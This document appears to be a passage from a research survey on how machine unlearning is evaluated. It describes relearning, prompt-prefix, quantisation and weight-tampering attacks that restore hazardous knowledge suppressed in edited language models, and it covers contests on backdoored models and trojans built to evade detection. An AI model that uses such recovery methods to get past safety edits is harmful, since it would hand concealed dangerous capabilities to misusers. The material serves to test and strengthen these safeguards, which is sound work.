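A test that trains the model, or searches for a prompt that elicits the answer, may itself supply that answer. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) make this objection in detail in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*.

Feng and colleagues began with Phi-1.5, a small language model released before TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors, so the model could not have known anything about them. They trained it on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions from the benchmark and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy rose significantly, although facts about one invented author should not help with another. The questions evidently share patterns that a model can exploit. A tester who saw the same rise in an edited model might wrongly conclude that the edit had only concealed the facts.

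Prompts can carry information too. In one published attack, a 100-token prefix raised an edited model's accuracy to nearly 55 per cent on about 1,300 WMDP questions. Each four-option answer takes two bits to encode, so Feng and colleagues estimated that reaching this accuracy would take about 1,430 bits of information, slightly less than the roughly 1,500 bits the prefix could hold.

This calculation shows only that the prefix had room for the answers. The attackers had developed it on fewer than ten questions, so they had no obvious way of putting the other answers into it. To support their case, Feng and colleagues trained a small model until it had memorised the test, used that model and seven questions to develop a prefix, and then gave the prefix to the ordinary version of the model. The ordinary version's accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. But it had not unlearned anything, so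 the prefix may have supplied answers or may only have helped the model use what it already knew.

Several results are hard to explain as teaching. Deeb and Roger tested a model that had never learned the birthdays and found that their design adds very little when the facts are truly independent. Feng and colleagues themselves cite an experiment by Jakub Łucki and co-authors, who trained an RMU model on just five samples from the retain set. Five samples can hardly contain the answers to the more than a thousand questions in WMDP biology, yet accuracy on them rose from 29.9 to 62.4 per cent, close to the 64.4 per cent before the edit.

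Compressing a model can undo an edit without adding any text. To save memory, developers often round a model's weights to fewer digits, which is called quantisation. Suppose an edit changes a weight from 0.412 to 0.418. Rounding to the nearest 0.05 turns both values into 0.40, so the edit disappears. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) argues that developers should test for this because they compress models whether or not anyone is attacking them. According to *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025), which describes that work, rounding increased the amount of supposedly forgotten knowledge by up to four times.

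Rounding does not always bring knowledge back. In that paper's own tests, it had a marginal effect on one model and none on another, and it made a third forget more. Knowledge that returns after rounding must still have been in the weights, but if none returns, it may still be there, because the edit may have made changes too large for rounding to undo.

Feng and colleagues also object that the results depend on the form of the answer. Under the prefix attack, the edited model's accuracy was 53.9 per cent when it had to choose a letter, but only 26.3 per cent when it had to write the answer itself. Fine-tuning produced a similar gap, especially in models edited with NPO.

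This affects how to read the results of Che and colleagues and of Deeb and Roger, who measured recovery with multiple-choice questions. A model cannot choose the right option for many unguessable facts unless some trace of them remains, so the removal was incomplete. It is less clear whether someone could get a useful explanation from the same model. Feng and colleagues recommend that testers limit and report how much information an attack can add, and that they give results for several answer formats.

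### Reading the internal representations

Testers can also look for traces of forgotten material in a model's internal activity rather than its answers. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, did this for large image models. They made a network unlearn 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1K, then compared it with the original network and a retrained one. They used centred kernel alignment, which measures whether two networks place the same pairs of images close together internally.

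Several methods matched the retrained network's accuracy fairly well, but in every case the edited network's internal features were closer to the original's than to the retrained network's. Kim and colleagues then edited only the last layer, which turns internal features into a label, and got similar features and accuracy-based scores. They conclude that most of the methods mainly change the last layer and leave the rest largely unchanged. The methods also ranked differently on internal features than on accuracy.

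However, an edited network starts from the original's weights, so some resemblance is expected, and it may come from the 900 classes the network was supposed to keep. The comparison shows that the edited networks differ from retrained ones, but it doesn't measure how much information they still contain about the 100 forgotten classes.

*Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) reports that images of a forgotten class can stay grouped together inside a network, and that an attacker can use this grouping to restore the class from a few examples. But in Kim and colleagues' pictures, the retrained network also grouped each forgotten class, although it had never trained on any of them. A network that has learned fur, stripes and ears from other animals can group photographs of tigers without having trained on any. As with relearning, a tester has to run the same attack on a retrained network before attributing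 the attack's success to a failure of the edit.

Jang and Lee (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, try to reverse the edit inside the model. They identify internal features associated with a class and restore them while the model is running. If the model recognises the class again, the edit had suppressed the information without deleting it. They conclude that output tests often miss information that remains in the model's internal features, and that this information poses a significant risk.

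A failed search is weak evidence of removal. Deeb and Roger point out that simple probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, found little knowledge in RMU models, although people could still extract the knowledge with carefully written prompts.

### Competition winners and their techniques

No published study appears to have put a winning entry from the NeurIPS or SemEval competition through a relearning, tampering or internal-representation test. Kleiman and colleagues reran the top three NeurIPS programs, but measured accuracy, membership inference, running time and the official score. Cadet and colleagues came closest. In their study, the runner-up and fifth-placed programs withstood the stronger attack on CIFAR-10, which was tailored like Hayes and colleagues' attack. This is good evidence that the two programs hide which images the model unlearned, but the attack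 did not test whether further training would restore anything.

The remaining evidence comes from studies of similar methods. AILS-NTUA, the SemEval winner, used gradient difference, which several studies have tested. The knowledge it suppressed returned almost completely in Che and colleagues' experiments. Hayes and colleagues tested a version for images and found that it made nearly 70 per cent of the images in the retain set easier to identify as training data. Deeb and Roger recovered most of the hidden facts that a model had learned in its original training, but not the birthdays they had taught it later. SemEval's invented biographies are most like those birthdays, so the most comparable result is fairly favourable to the winner.

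AILS-NTUA made its changes through low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. Che and colleagues used adapters mainly to attack edited models, but ELM is also designed to make its edit through low-rank updates, and tampering restored all of the original model's accuracy. ELM's failure alone does not show that adapters were the cause, since RMU and gradient difference also failed.

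*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) covers six methods, including the weight subtraction used by another SemEval team, GIL-IIMAS UNAM. It concludes that such methods tend either to leave knowledge that a user can revive by emphasising keywords in the prompt, or to damage the model severely. The team's own 7B results showed severe damage.

Many leading NeurIPS programs reset part of the network and retrained it. Resetting a weight destroys what it stored, but the runner-up did not reset 70 per cent of the weights in the convolutional layers. Hayes and colleagues tested a related method that resets the layers nearest the output and retrains them on the retain set. Their tailored attack did much better against this method than the usual attack did. Deeb and Roger's experiment with two halves of a model used no resetting, but it shows why partial changes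 are risky, because the facts survived in the half that the edit had not touched. The runner-up's resistance to Cadet and colleagues' attack is more direct evidence, and it suggests that a partial reset can remove the information.

### When concealment is enough

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that removal is more than safety strictly requires. If a company never releases a model's weights, outsiders can only send it prompts, and Che and colleagues' results suggest that concealment can work well against prompts. Their best prompt attack raised RR's accuracy on hazardous questions only from 0.26 to 0.28, while tampering raised it to 0.66. For a closed model, 0.28 is the more relevant figure. Requiring removal could also make a model much less useful, as with TAR.

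*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) similarly says that suppressing outputs can protect against people who only use a model through its normal interface, but that protecting against people who hold the weights requires true forgetting, which remains an open problem. Someone who publishes the weights of a model that once contained hazardous knowledge therefore cannot rely on concealment.

Some requests are only about outputs. A songwriter who asks a company to stop its model from reproducing a lyric may be satisfied if the model never prints it again. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and Khatua (2026) study such requests and measure success by whether the model still reproduces the song or book. Even suppressing outputs is hard to do selectively. When they chose the forget set using the same passages they would later test, the model almost stopped reproducing those passages,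 but it also lost much of its ability to continue texts nobody had asked it to suppress.

If Anna wants a model to stop giving out her phone number, hiding the number may be enough. It may not be enough if she wants to conceal that her data was ever used, as the random strings in Hayes and colleagues' experiment show. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) separates the risk of revealing that data was used from the question of whether the data still influences the model.

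Hiding a capability in a closed model also protects less than the RR result suggests, because testers can try only a small fraction of possible prompts. Che and colleagues propose using the results of tampering, such as fine-tuning, as a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt might achieve. On 64 of their 65 edited models, fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best of the five prompt attacks, and on 60 it did at least as well as a private attack developed by the UK AI Security Institute.

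A company can also undo the concealment by changing its own model. Compressing models by rounding their weights has restored seemingly removed knowledge in some cases, and training on unrelated data restored it in Doshi and Stickland's experiments. A company that relies on concealment would have to repeat its tests whenever it compresses the model, trains it further or lets customers do either.

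## Competition designs that resist overfitting and gaming

Organisers cannot run every test someone might later try on a winning program, but they can make it hard to win with a program that removes little. The table compares nine designs, each of which mainly supports one of the four things a trustworthy result needs: a score that repeats on fresh data, a score that measures removal, removal that survives other tests, and a ranking that carries over to other models and data.

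| Design | What it protects | Where organisers have used it | Main cost | Best objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code submission | Score measures removal | NeurIPS, SemEval, TrojAI | Secure machines for strangers' programs | Bugs can decide the ranking |
| Fresh private forget sets | Score repeats | NeurIPS, SemEval | More runs, and sometimes more retrained models | One new set cannot separate close entries |
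| Final scoring on unseen data and model designs | Ranking carries over | Partly in Anti-BAD; at NeurIPS only after the contest | New models to train | Penalises methods that need tuning |
| Undisclosed attacks, published afterwards | Score measures removal | NeurIPS | Each attack stays secret for only one contest | Outsiders find faults too late |
| Ladder-style release of scores | Score repeats | Apparently no removal contest | Almost none | Guarantees little with few forget sets |
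| Utility threshold, product or average | Score measures removal without ruining the model | SemEval, NeurIPS, Anti-BAD | Good tests of utility | Every formula favours some trade-off |
| Held-out kinds of attack | Removal survives other tests | Apparently no removal contest | More tests per entry | The list is never complete |
| Paid attacker track | Removal survives other tests | Apparently no removal contest | Prizes, and running every attack on every entry | Failure may only mean weak attackers |
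| Audit of winners before prizes | Score is genuine and repeats | Partly in Anti-BAD | A few extra runs | A faulty metric passes the audit |

### Running and checking the entrants' code

Code submission keeps the private data away from entrants, but organisers then have to run strangers' software. Reese and colleagues report that in TrojAI each program ran in its own virtual machine with its own graphics processor, and each team had to name a contact at its institution in case the program did something suspicious. NIST set aside two of its six virtual machines so that teams could test their programs there before the real evaluation.

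Researchers usually watch their code as it runs, but when nobody can step in, a small bug can lower a team's ranking. Ramakrishna and colleagues report that the SemEval team Atyaephyra submitted a program that stopped too early on the 7B model and scored badly. The team fixed the bug in time for the 1B model and came third. Trial runs on public data would catch many such errors.

Organisers can avoid this work by letting entrants score their own models. U&Me Workshop's *The Genμ Challenge @ U&Me 2025 Workshop* (2025) announced a contest to remove chosen concepts from image generators. According to *About the Challenge*, entrants ran the scoring program in an online notebook and uploaded the resulting file to Kaggle. After technical problems on Kaggle, the organisers decided to consider only the final models that teams sent them. With the models, the organisers could check the scores, but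 entrants knew the target concepts and could still tune their models to the scoring program.

Reproducing a winning entry before paying the prize guards against leaks, manual work and lucky runs. The Anti-BAD Challenge requires code and a report from its top three teams. The NeurIPS organisers had their entrants' code but could not reproduce the fifth-placed program. An audit should therefore repeat the whole procedure with new random seeds and check whether the score stays within a range announced in advance. Such an audit cannot reveal a bad metric, however. The SemEval winner's model answered a question about a birth date with "252525252525…", and it might have passed any such audit.

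### How many forget sets a ranking needs

The NeurIPS organisers drew one fresh forget set for the final ranking. A simple calculation shows how many they would need to separate two close entries. The figures are illustrative. Suppose that each program's score varies from one forget set to another with a standard deviation σ of 0.03, and that the better program leads by an average of Δ = 0.02. If each program runs on its own randomly drawn forget sets, the number needed per program is

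*n* = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / Δ² = 2 · 7.84 · 0.0009 / 0.0004 ≈ 35

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference where there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance (the test's power) of detecting a real difference of this size.

Organisers need fewer sets if both programs run on the same ones, because a hard forget set then lowers both scores. If ρ is the correlation between the two programs' scores, the number becomes

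*n* = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² · (1 − ρ) / Δ²

This gives about 18 sets for a correlation of 0.5 and about 7 for 0.8, plus one or two because the formula slightly underestimates the number needed when samples are small. With a single shared forget set and a correlation of 0.5, the worse program would win about one time in four.

Going by figures from the NeurIPS contest, retraining the models needed for 35 forget sets would take about 1,400 hours on one machine. The contest's forget set was about 2 per cent of the training photographs, so 35 sets would fit into the data without overlapping. Each set needs 512 retrained models, which makes 17,920 in total. Programs had about 56 seconds per model, roughly a fifth of the time retraining takes, so retraining one model takes nearly five minutes. The organisers could use the same retrained models for every entry.

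Running the entries would take far more computing time. Each entry could take up to eight hours per forget set, or 280 hours for all 35. Running one entry from each of 1,121 teams could take up to about 36 years on one machine. Running only the best 20 could take up to about 230 days, or 12 days on 20 machines. Organisers could rank all entries on one or two sets and run only the finalists on all 35, although a good program might then miss the final by bad luck.

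SemEval's formula needs no retrained models, so its organisers could have created new forget sets by dividing the private documents differently. Testing five finalists on 35 divisions would have taken 175 runs, compared with the more than 100 submissions that Ramakrishna and colleagues ran on one computer with eight graphics processors. But these divisions would reuse the same documents, so they would show how stable a score is on that collection, not how well a program performs on a new one.

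Each poisoned model in a trojan contest is a test case. TrojAI's image removal round had 287 public models for practice but only 24 for testing. Reese and colleagues list 28,235 leftover models from across the programme, some surplus and others not accurate enough for release, so adding image models might have been fairly easy. None of the leftovers were large language models, and the 23 models in the language-model removal round alone took up 193 gigabytes.

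More forget sets would also protect against overfitting better than the Ladder, which publishes a score only when a team clearly improves. The Ladder's guarantee depends on the number of independent test cases. With two forget sets and 400 entries, Blum and Hardt's formula, leaving out constants, gives an upper limit on the error that is larger than 1, so it guarantees nothing. Rounding the published scores still has no downside and gives entrants less to tune on. Limiting submissions also reduces the risk of overfitting. NIST limited how often TrojAI teams could submit, and the Anti-BAD Challenge set daily limits.

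### Scoring on models nobody has seen

The Anti-BAD Challenge tested whether a ranking would hold up on new models. According to its *Starter Kit*, entrants received three backdoored language models for each task. Two of the six tasks involved text generation, two involved classification and two were multilingual. From November 2025 to January 2026, teams worked on one collection of models. They then received new models and inputs for the final test. The Anti-BAD Challenge (2026) published both sets of results.

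| Entry | Development score | Rank | Final score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIST_ICT | 93.10 | 1 | 90.98 | 1 |
| UNIST (better of two accounts in development) | 91.54 | 2 | 87.07 | 2 |
| ptrcklv | 89.97 | 3 | 86.76 | 3 |
| nidala | 87.47 | 5 | 81.00 | 7 |
| trkosire | 79.35 | 8 | 83.67 | 5 |
| ibaharul | 79.09 | 9 | 83.85 | 4 |
| Clean models | 90.51 | – | 87.45 | – |
| Baseline (averages the weights of the given models) | 87.38 | – | 81.15 | – |

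The top three teams kept their places, which is good evidence that they had not merely tuned their methods to the first collection. The order below them changed a lot. The two teams that climbed scored about 41 on one multilingual task during development and about 94 on its counterpart in the final, so they may simply have fixed a fault. Readers cannot tell from the table which changes came from such repairs and which came from the new models.

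The overall ranking also hides differences between tasks. AIST_ICT won because of its results on classification and one multilingual task, but it scored slightly below the baseline on both text generation tasks. Someone who wants to repair a chatbot would learn more from the text generation scores than from the overall ranking.

The winner also scored higher than models that had never had a backdoor. A repair can do no more than remove the backdoor completely, so the extra points must come from something else. Entrants had three models per task, and combining three models is often more accurate than using one. Entrants submitted outputs, so a team could also have screened the inputs and made its answers safer than an ordinary clean model's. If the organisers published separate scores for utility and backdoor mitigation, readers could see which one raised the overall score.

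A stricter version would use new kinds of data and model designs in the final. The best objection, from Triantafillou and colleagues, is that a method that does poorly on a new data set with little tuning might do well with more. Organisers can reduce this problem by requiring programs that tune themselves. TrojAI required official test entries to include a way to retrain the detector on a new population of models, so that the software would remain useful after the contest.

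### Testing the metric before the contest

All these designs can make a ranking more repeatable even if the score measures the wrong thing. Organisers can check the score in advance on models whose history they know. They train some models with the forget set and others without it, hide the labels, and test whether the metric separates the two groups.

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, tested whether 12 metrics could distinguish models that had learned a set of facts from models that hadn't. They used the version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights and 400 questions about invented authors from the TOFU benchmark. Thirty models had learned the facts, some from question-and-answer pairs and others from biographies or reworded text. Thirty more had trained on similar material without those facts. They call a metric faithful if it gives higher scores to the first group,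 and measure this by AUC, the chance that a random model from the first group scores higher than a random one from the second.

They also tested whether a metric's verdict would last. From about 400 edited models, they kept those that the metric judged to have forgotten the facts and that had lost no more than 20 per cent of their utility. They then compressed these models by rounding the weights, or trained them again on the forget set. If *m* is the amount of knowledge that the metric detects, the two measures of robustness are:

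rounding: *Q* = min(1, *m* before / *m* after)

relearning: *R* = min(1, gain in *m* for the retrained model / gain in *m* for the edited model)

(The paper's text swaps the labels "before" and "after", which would reward a metric whose result changed.) A *Q* of 0.5 means that the detected knowledge doubled after rounding. An *R* of 0.5 means that the edited model regained twice as much as a model that had never seen the data. In both cases the metric had indicated success too early. Robustness is the harmonic mean of *Q* and *R*, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness.

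| Metric | What it measures | Faithfulness | Rounding | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | How little of a text's beginning the model needs to complete the rest | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | Share of tokens the model predicts correctly | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | Probability of wrong answers compared with the right one | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
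| ROUGE | Overlap with the expected text | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Loss-based membership attack | Whether the model finds the text familiar | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| MinK++ | A membership attack based on the least likely tokens | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

SemEval's score relied partly on ROUGE-L and a loss-based attack, which ranked eighth and eleventh of 12 overall in this comparison. ROUGE-L's faithfulness of 0.79 means that it would put about 190 of the 900 possible pairs of models in the wrong order. The loss-based attack is much better at telling the two groups of models apart, but rounding the weights often reversed its result.

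The order of the leading metrics is less certain. With 30 models in each group, a common approximation gives a standard error of about 0.04 for an AUC of 0.92, so scores of 0.92 and 0.95 are too close to rank reliably.

A metric that works for one kind of model may not work for another. *Open-MMUnlearning* repeats Dorna and colleagues' test with 13 metrics on a model that handles images and text. BLEU, another measure of word overlap, came first with 0.950, and ROUGE-L was second with 0.921. ROUGE-L scored 0.964 for relearning, compared with 0.48 for ROUGE in the earlier test. A metric that compares the model's answers with those of a retrained model was best at telling the two groups apart, with an AUC of 0.991. Min-K%++ came last in both studies.

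A metric with a perfect AUC could still misjudge edited models, because neither group contains any. It could separate models trained on Anna's phone number from models that were not, yet give full marks to an edited model that answers every question about her with "6 6 6 6…". Organisers should therefore also score a few artificial entries whose quality they know, such as the untouched model, a ruined model, one that produces nonsense only for the forget set, and a retrained model, and check that the retrained model ranks first.

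The paper's own comparison of ten unlearning methods, which averages forgetting, utility and robustness, fails this check. The untouched model, with nothing removed, scores 0.622, only 0.016 below the retrained model, which represents perfect removal and scores 0.638. Three methods score higher than the retrained model, and three score lower than the untouched one. A contest with this formula could give first prize to a program for exceeding the retrained model's score, even though matching that model is the goal. By contrast, on Dorna and colleagues' combined score, the untouched model gets 0.00, the retrained model gets 0.58, and no method scores above 0.53.

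Training 60 small models would cost little compared with the 512 retrained models that the NeurIPS contest needed for each forget set. Doing the same for a large model would cost much more, but organisers can at least test a metric on a smaller model of the same family.

### Thresholds, products and averages

Dorna and colleagues' results also show how much depends on how a contest combines its scores. They grouped their measures into forgetting, privacy and utility, much as SemEval did, but took the harmonic mean of the three instead of a plain average. The last column gives the result recalculated with a plain average.

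| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Harmonic mean | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.59 |
| Untouched | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.37 |

Gradient difference came last of eight methods under the harmonic mean but would come second under the plain average, while SimNPO comes first under both. The gradient difference model forgot far more than the retrained model did, so it scored almost full marks for forgetting and almost none for privacy. A plain average lets the high forgetting score make up for the low privacy score.

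A product or harmonic mean prevents this, but the total score then depends almost entirely on the weakest component. For example, AltPO beats gradient difference because its privacy score is 0.06 instead of 0.003, although both scores are very poor. Random variation in a component that is close to zero can also change the ranking.

The Anti-BAD Challenge's pages give two different scoring formulas. The task description defines the score as utility minus the attack success rate, which ranks entries exactly as an average of utility and mitigation (1 minus the attack success rate) would. The results page uses the geometric mean, the square root of utility times mitigation. A ruined model that gets every normal input wrong and never produces the attacker's answer scores 0 under either formula. An untouched model with 90 per cent utility whose backdoor always works scores −0.1 under subtraction,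 so it would rank below the ruined model. Under the geometric mean, both score 0.

A utility threshold excludes ruined models before ranking, and scoring by a product or harmonic mean then stops entrants from trading one goal for another. Both work only as well as the utility test. SemEval's threshold used multiple-choice questions, and a model that could no longer name the city with the Eiffel Tower still passed. Publishing every component score takes no extra work and lets readers apply their own weights.

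### Whether to keep the metric secret

The NeurIPS organisers hid their attacks so that entrants would write good unlearning programs rather than programs tailored to details of the evaluation. An entrant who knew that the attacks used only the probability of the correct age group could have adjusted that probability to resemble a retrained model's and ignored the probabilities of the other nine groups.

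Secrecy also makes the test more realistic, because a company that deletes a customer's data does not know which attack somebody will try on its model. The SemEval organisers published their scoring script, so limits on official entries did little to stop teams from tuning to the formula.

But a secret metric is harder to improve, because few outsiders can find its faults. Feng and colleagues, for example, needed to see how some popular unlearning tests worked to show that the tests add new information to the model. In the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a participant discovered that the practice models contained accidental clues, and the organisers banned the use of those clues. If the organisers had hidden the practice models, the clues might have decided the ranking without anybody noticing.

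The NeurIPS organisers examined the weaknesses of their metric only after the contest had ended and the prizes were decided. They had underrated the winning program by starting every edit from the same original model. They had also chosen and tested each threshold on the same models, which did not change the order of the leading methods, but they could not have known that in advance. An outside statistician with access to the code could have warned them about the thresholds before the contest opened.

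Secrecy also protects less than it seems to, because entrants learn something about the metric from every score. The NeurIPS team that finished eighth never saw the attacks, yet it doubled the baseline's score by trying changes and keeping those that raised its score. Entrants who see only a score also cannot tell whether a low score is due to poor removal or a quirk of the test.

Organisers lose very little by hiding only the test cases, but if they hide the method of measurement, they lose the outside criticism that would improve it. In TrojAI, NIST published its testing software and practice models, and kept only the test and holdout models secret.

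A removal contest could publish its definition of removal, the scoring code and the types of attack it will use, while hiding the forget sets, prompts and random seeds. If the organisers also want to keep one attack secret, they can show it to a few reviewers who are not competing. Before the contest, they can publish a hash of the attack's code, a short string that would no longer match if anyone changed the file. When they release the code afterwards, anyone can use the hash to check that the organisers did not change it after seeing the entries.

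Release matters because it lets others use and criticise the metric, as Kleiman and his co-authors did when they ran the NeurIPS scoring code on other images. It also means the next contest needs a new secret attack.

### Attacks that entrants did not prepare for

New examples of a familiar attack are a weaker test than a different kind of attack. *Open-MMUnlearning* scores its ten methods against attacks on the model itself (rounding, relearning and probes of its internal activity) and separately against membership inference attacks on its outputs. Two of the methods damaged the model severely. Among the other eight, the two rankings are almost reversed:

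| Method | Resistance to attacks on the model | Rank | Resistance to membership attacks | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.894 | 1 | 0.619 | 7 |
| MMUnlearner | 0.889 | 2 | 0.590 | 8 |
| NPO | 0.873 | 3 | 0.714 | 5 |
| RMU | 0.846 | 4 | 0.770 | 4 |
| MANU | 0.839 | 5 | 0.777 | 3 |
| KL | 0.833 | 6 | 0.800 | 2 |
| MIP-Editor | 0.828 | 7 | 0.814 | 1 |
| UNDIAL | 0.826 | 8 | 0.677 | 6 |

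If a contest had used only one of these kinds of attack, its winner would have ranked seventh of eight on the other. The retrained model scores 0.839 and 0.799, so a higher score does not always mean better removal. But a contest that tested only relearning and rounding would not have shown that gradient difference and MMUnlearner are clearly worse than the retrained model against membership attacks.

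Organisers could therefore use membership attacks for the public leaderboard and keep relearning attacks for the final. They would have to say in advance that the final will include other kinds of attack. They would also have to run each attack on a retrained model, since an attack can seem to succeed by teaching the model the answer. The Genμ contest included adversarial prompts, which try to make an image generator produce the forgotten concept, but entrants ran the test themselves. ECCV (2026), a computer vision conference, listed a third Workshop and Challenge on Unlearning and Model Editing for 9 September 2026, but no ranking from it appears to be public.

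Organisers cannot think of every attack, so they could pay other people to look for more. Attackers would receive the finalists' edited models and submit programs that try to recover the forgotten facts. The organisers know the facts, so they can check each answer. They would run every attack on every finalist, and also on a retrained model to see how many answers the attack gets right by guessing. They would pay attackers only for facts recovered beyond that number. With ten finalists, ten attacks and one retrained model, this means 110 runs per forget set.

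No removal contest seems to have tested whether such attackers would change its ranking. The nearest result comes from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, where one team designed trojans to evade detection. The organisers' best detector had done well on ordinary trojans but did little better than guessing on these. Results from unlearning research are mixed. In Che and colleagues' experiments, the method with the best unlearning score lost nearly all its advantage when they tampered with the weights, while Hayes and colleagues' stronger attack left the order of methods much the same.

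The main objection is that a failed attack proves little if the attackers were weak. *SVELA at EVALITA 2026* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that shows how serious this problem is. The contest used language models that had learned about invented actors and then unlearned some of them. Entrants' programs had to decide, for each actor or single fact, whether the model still knew it, had forgotten it or had never seen it.

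Entrants to the contest submitted code, which the organisers ran on hidden models covering two sizes and five unlearning methods. The final score averaged the results over all combinations of size and method, so a program could not win by recognising the traces of only one method. Entrants could also examine the models' weights and internal activity.

The results were close to guessing. The competition scored programs by macro-F1, which combines how many cases a program finds with how often it is right for each of the three answers, then averages the three results. The winning program scored 0.356 on whole actors with the larger model, and 0.334 on single facts. In the data, 64 per cent of the facts were retained, 16 per cent forgotten and 20 per cent never used. If the hidden tests had the same mix, random guessing in these proportions would score about 0.333.

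Savelli and colleagues found retained facts comparatively easy to identify, with F1 scores of about 0.65 to 0.78, but a program that always answered "retained" would score 0.78 on that class. For forgotten facts, the best F1 score was 0.177, compared with 0.16 for guessing each class in proportion to its frequency.

The programs were hardly better than guessing at recognising facts the model was supposed to have kept, so their failure to find forgotten facts is weak evidence that those facts were gone. Otherwise, confusion between forgotten facts and facts the model never saw could be a sign of success, because good unlearning should make the two look alike. An attacker track needs the same kind of check. Organisers should include a few models that still hold the information, and treat an attacker's failure on the finalists as evidence of removal only if that attacker succeeds on those models.
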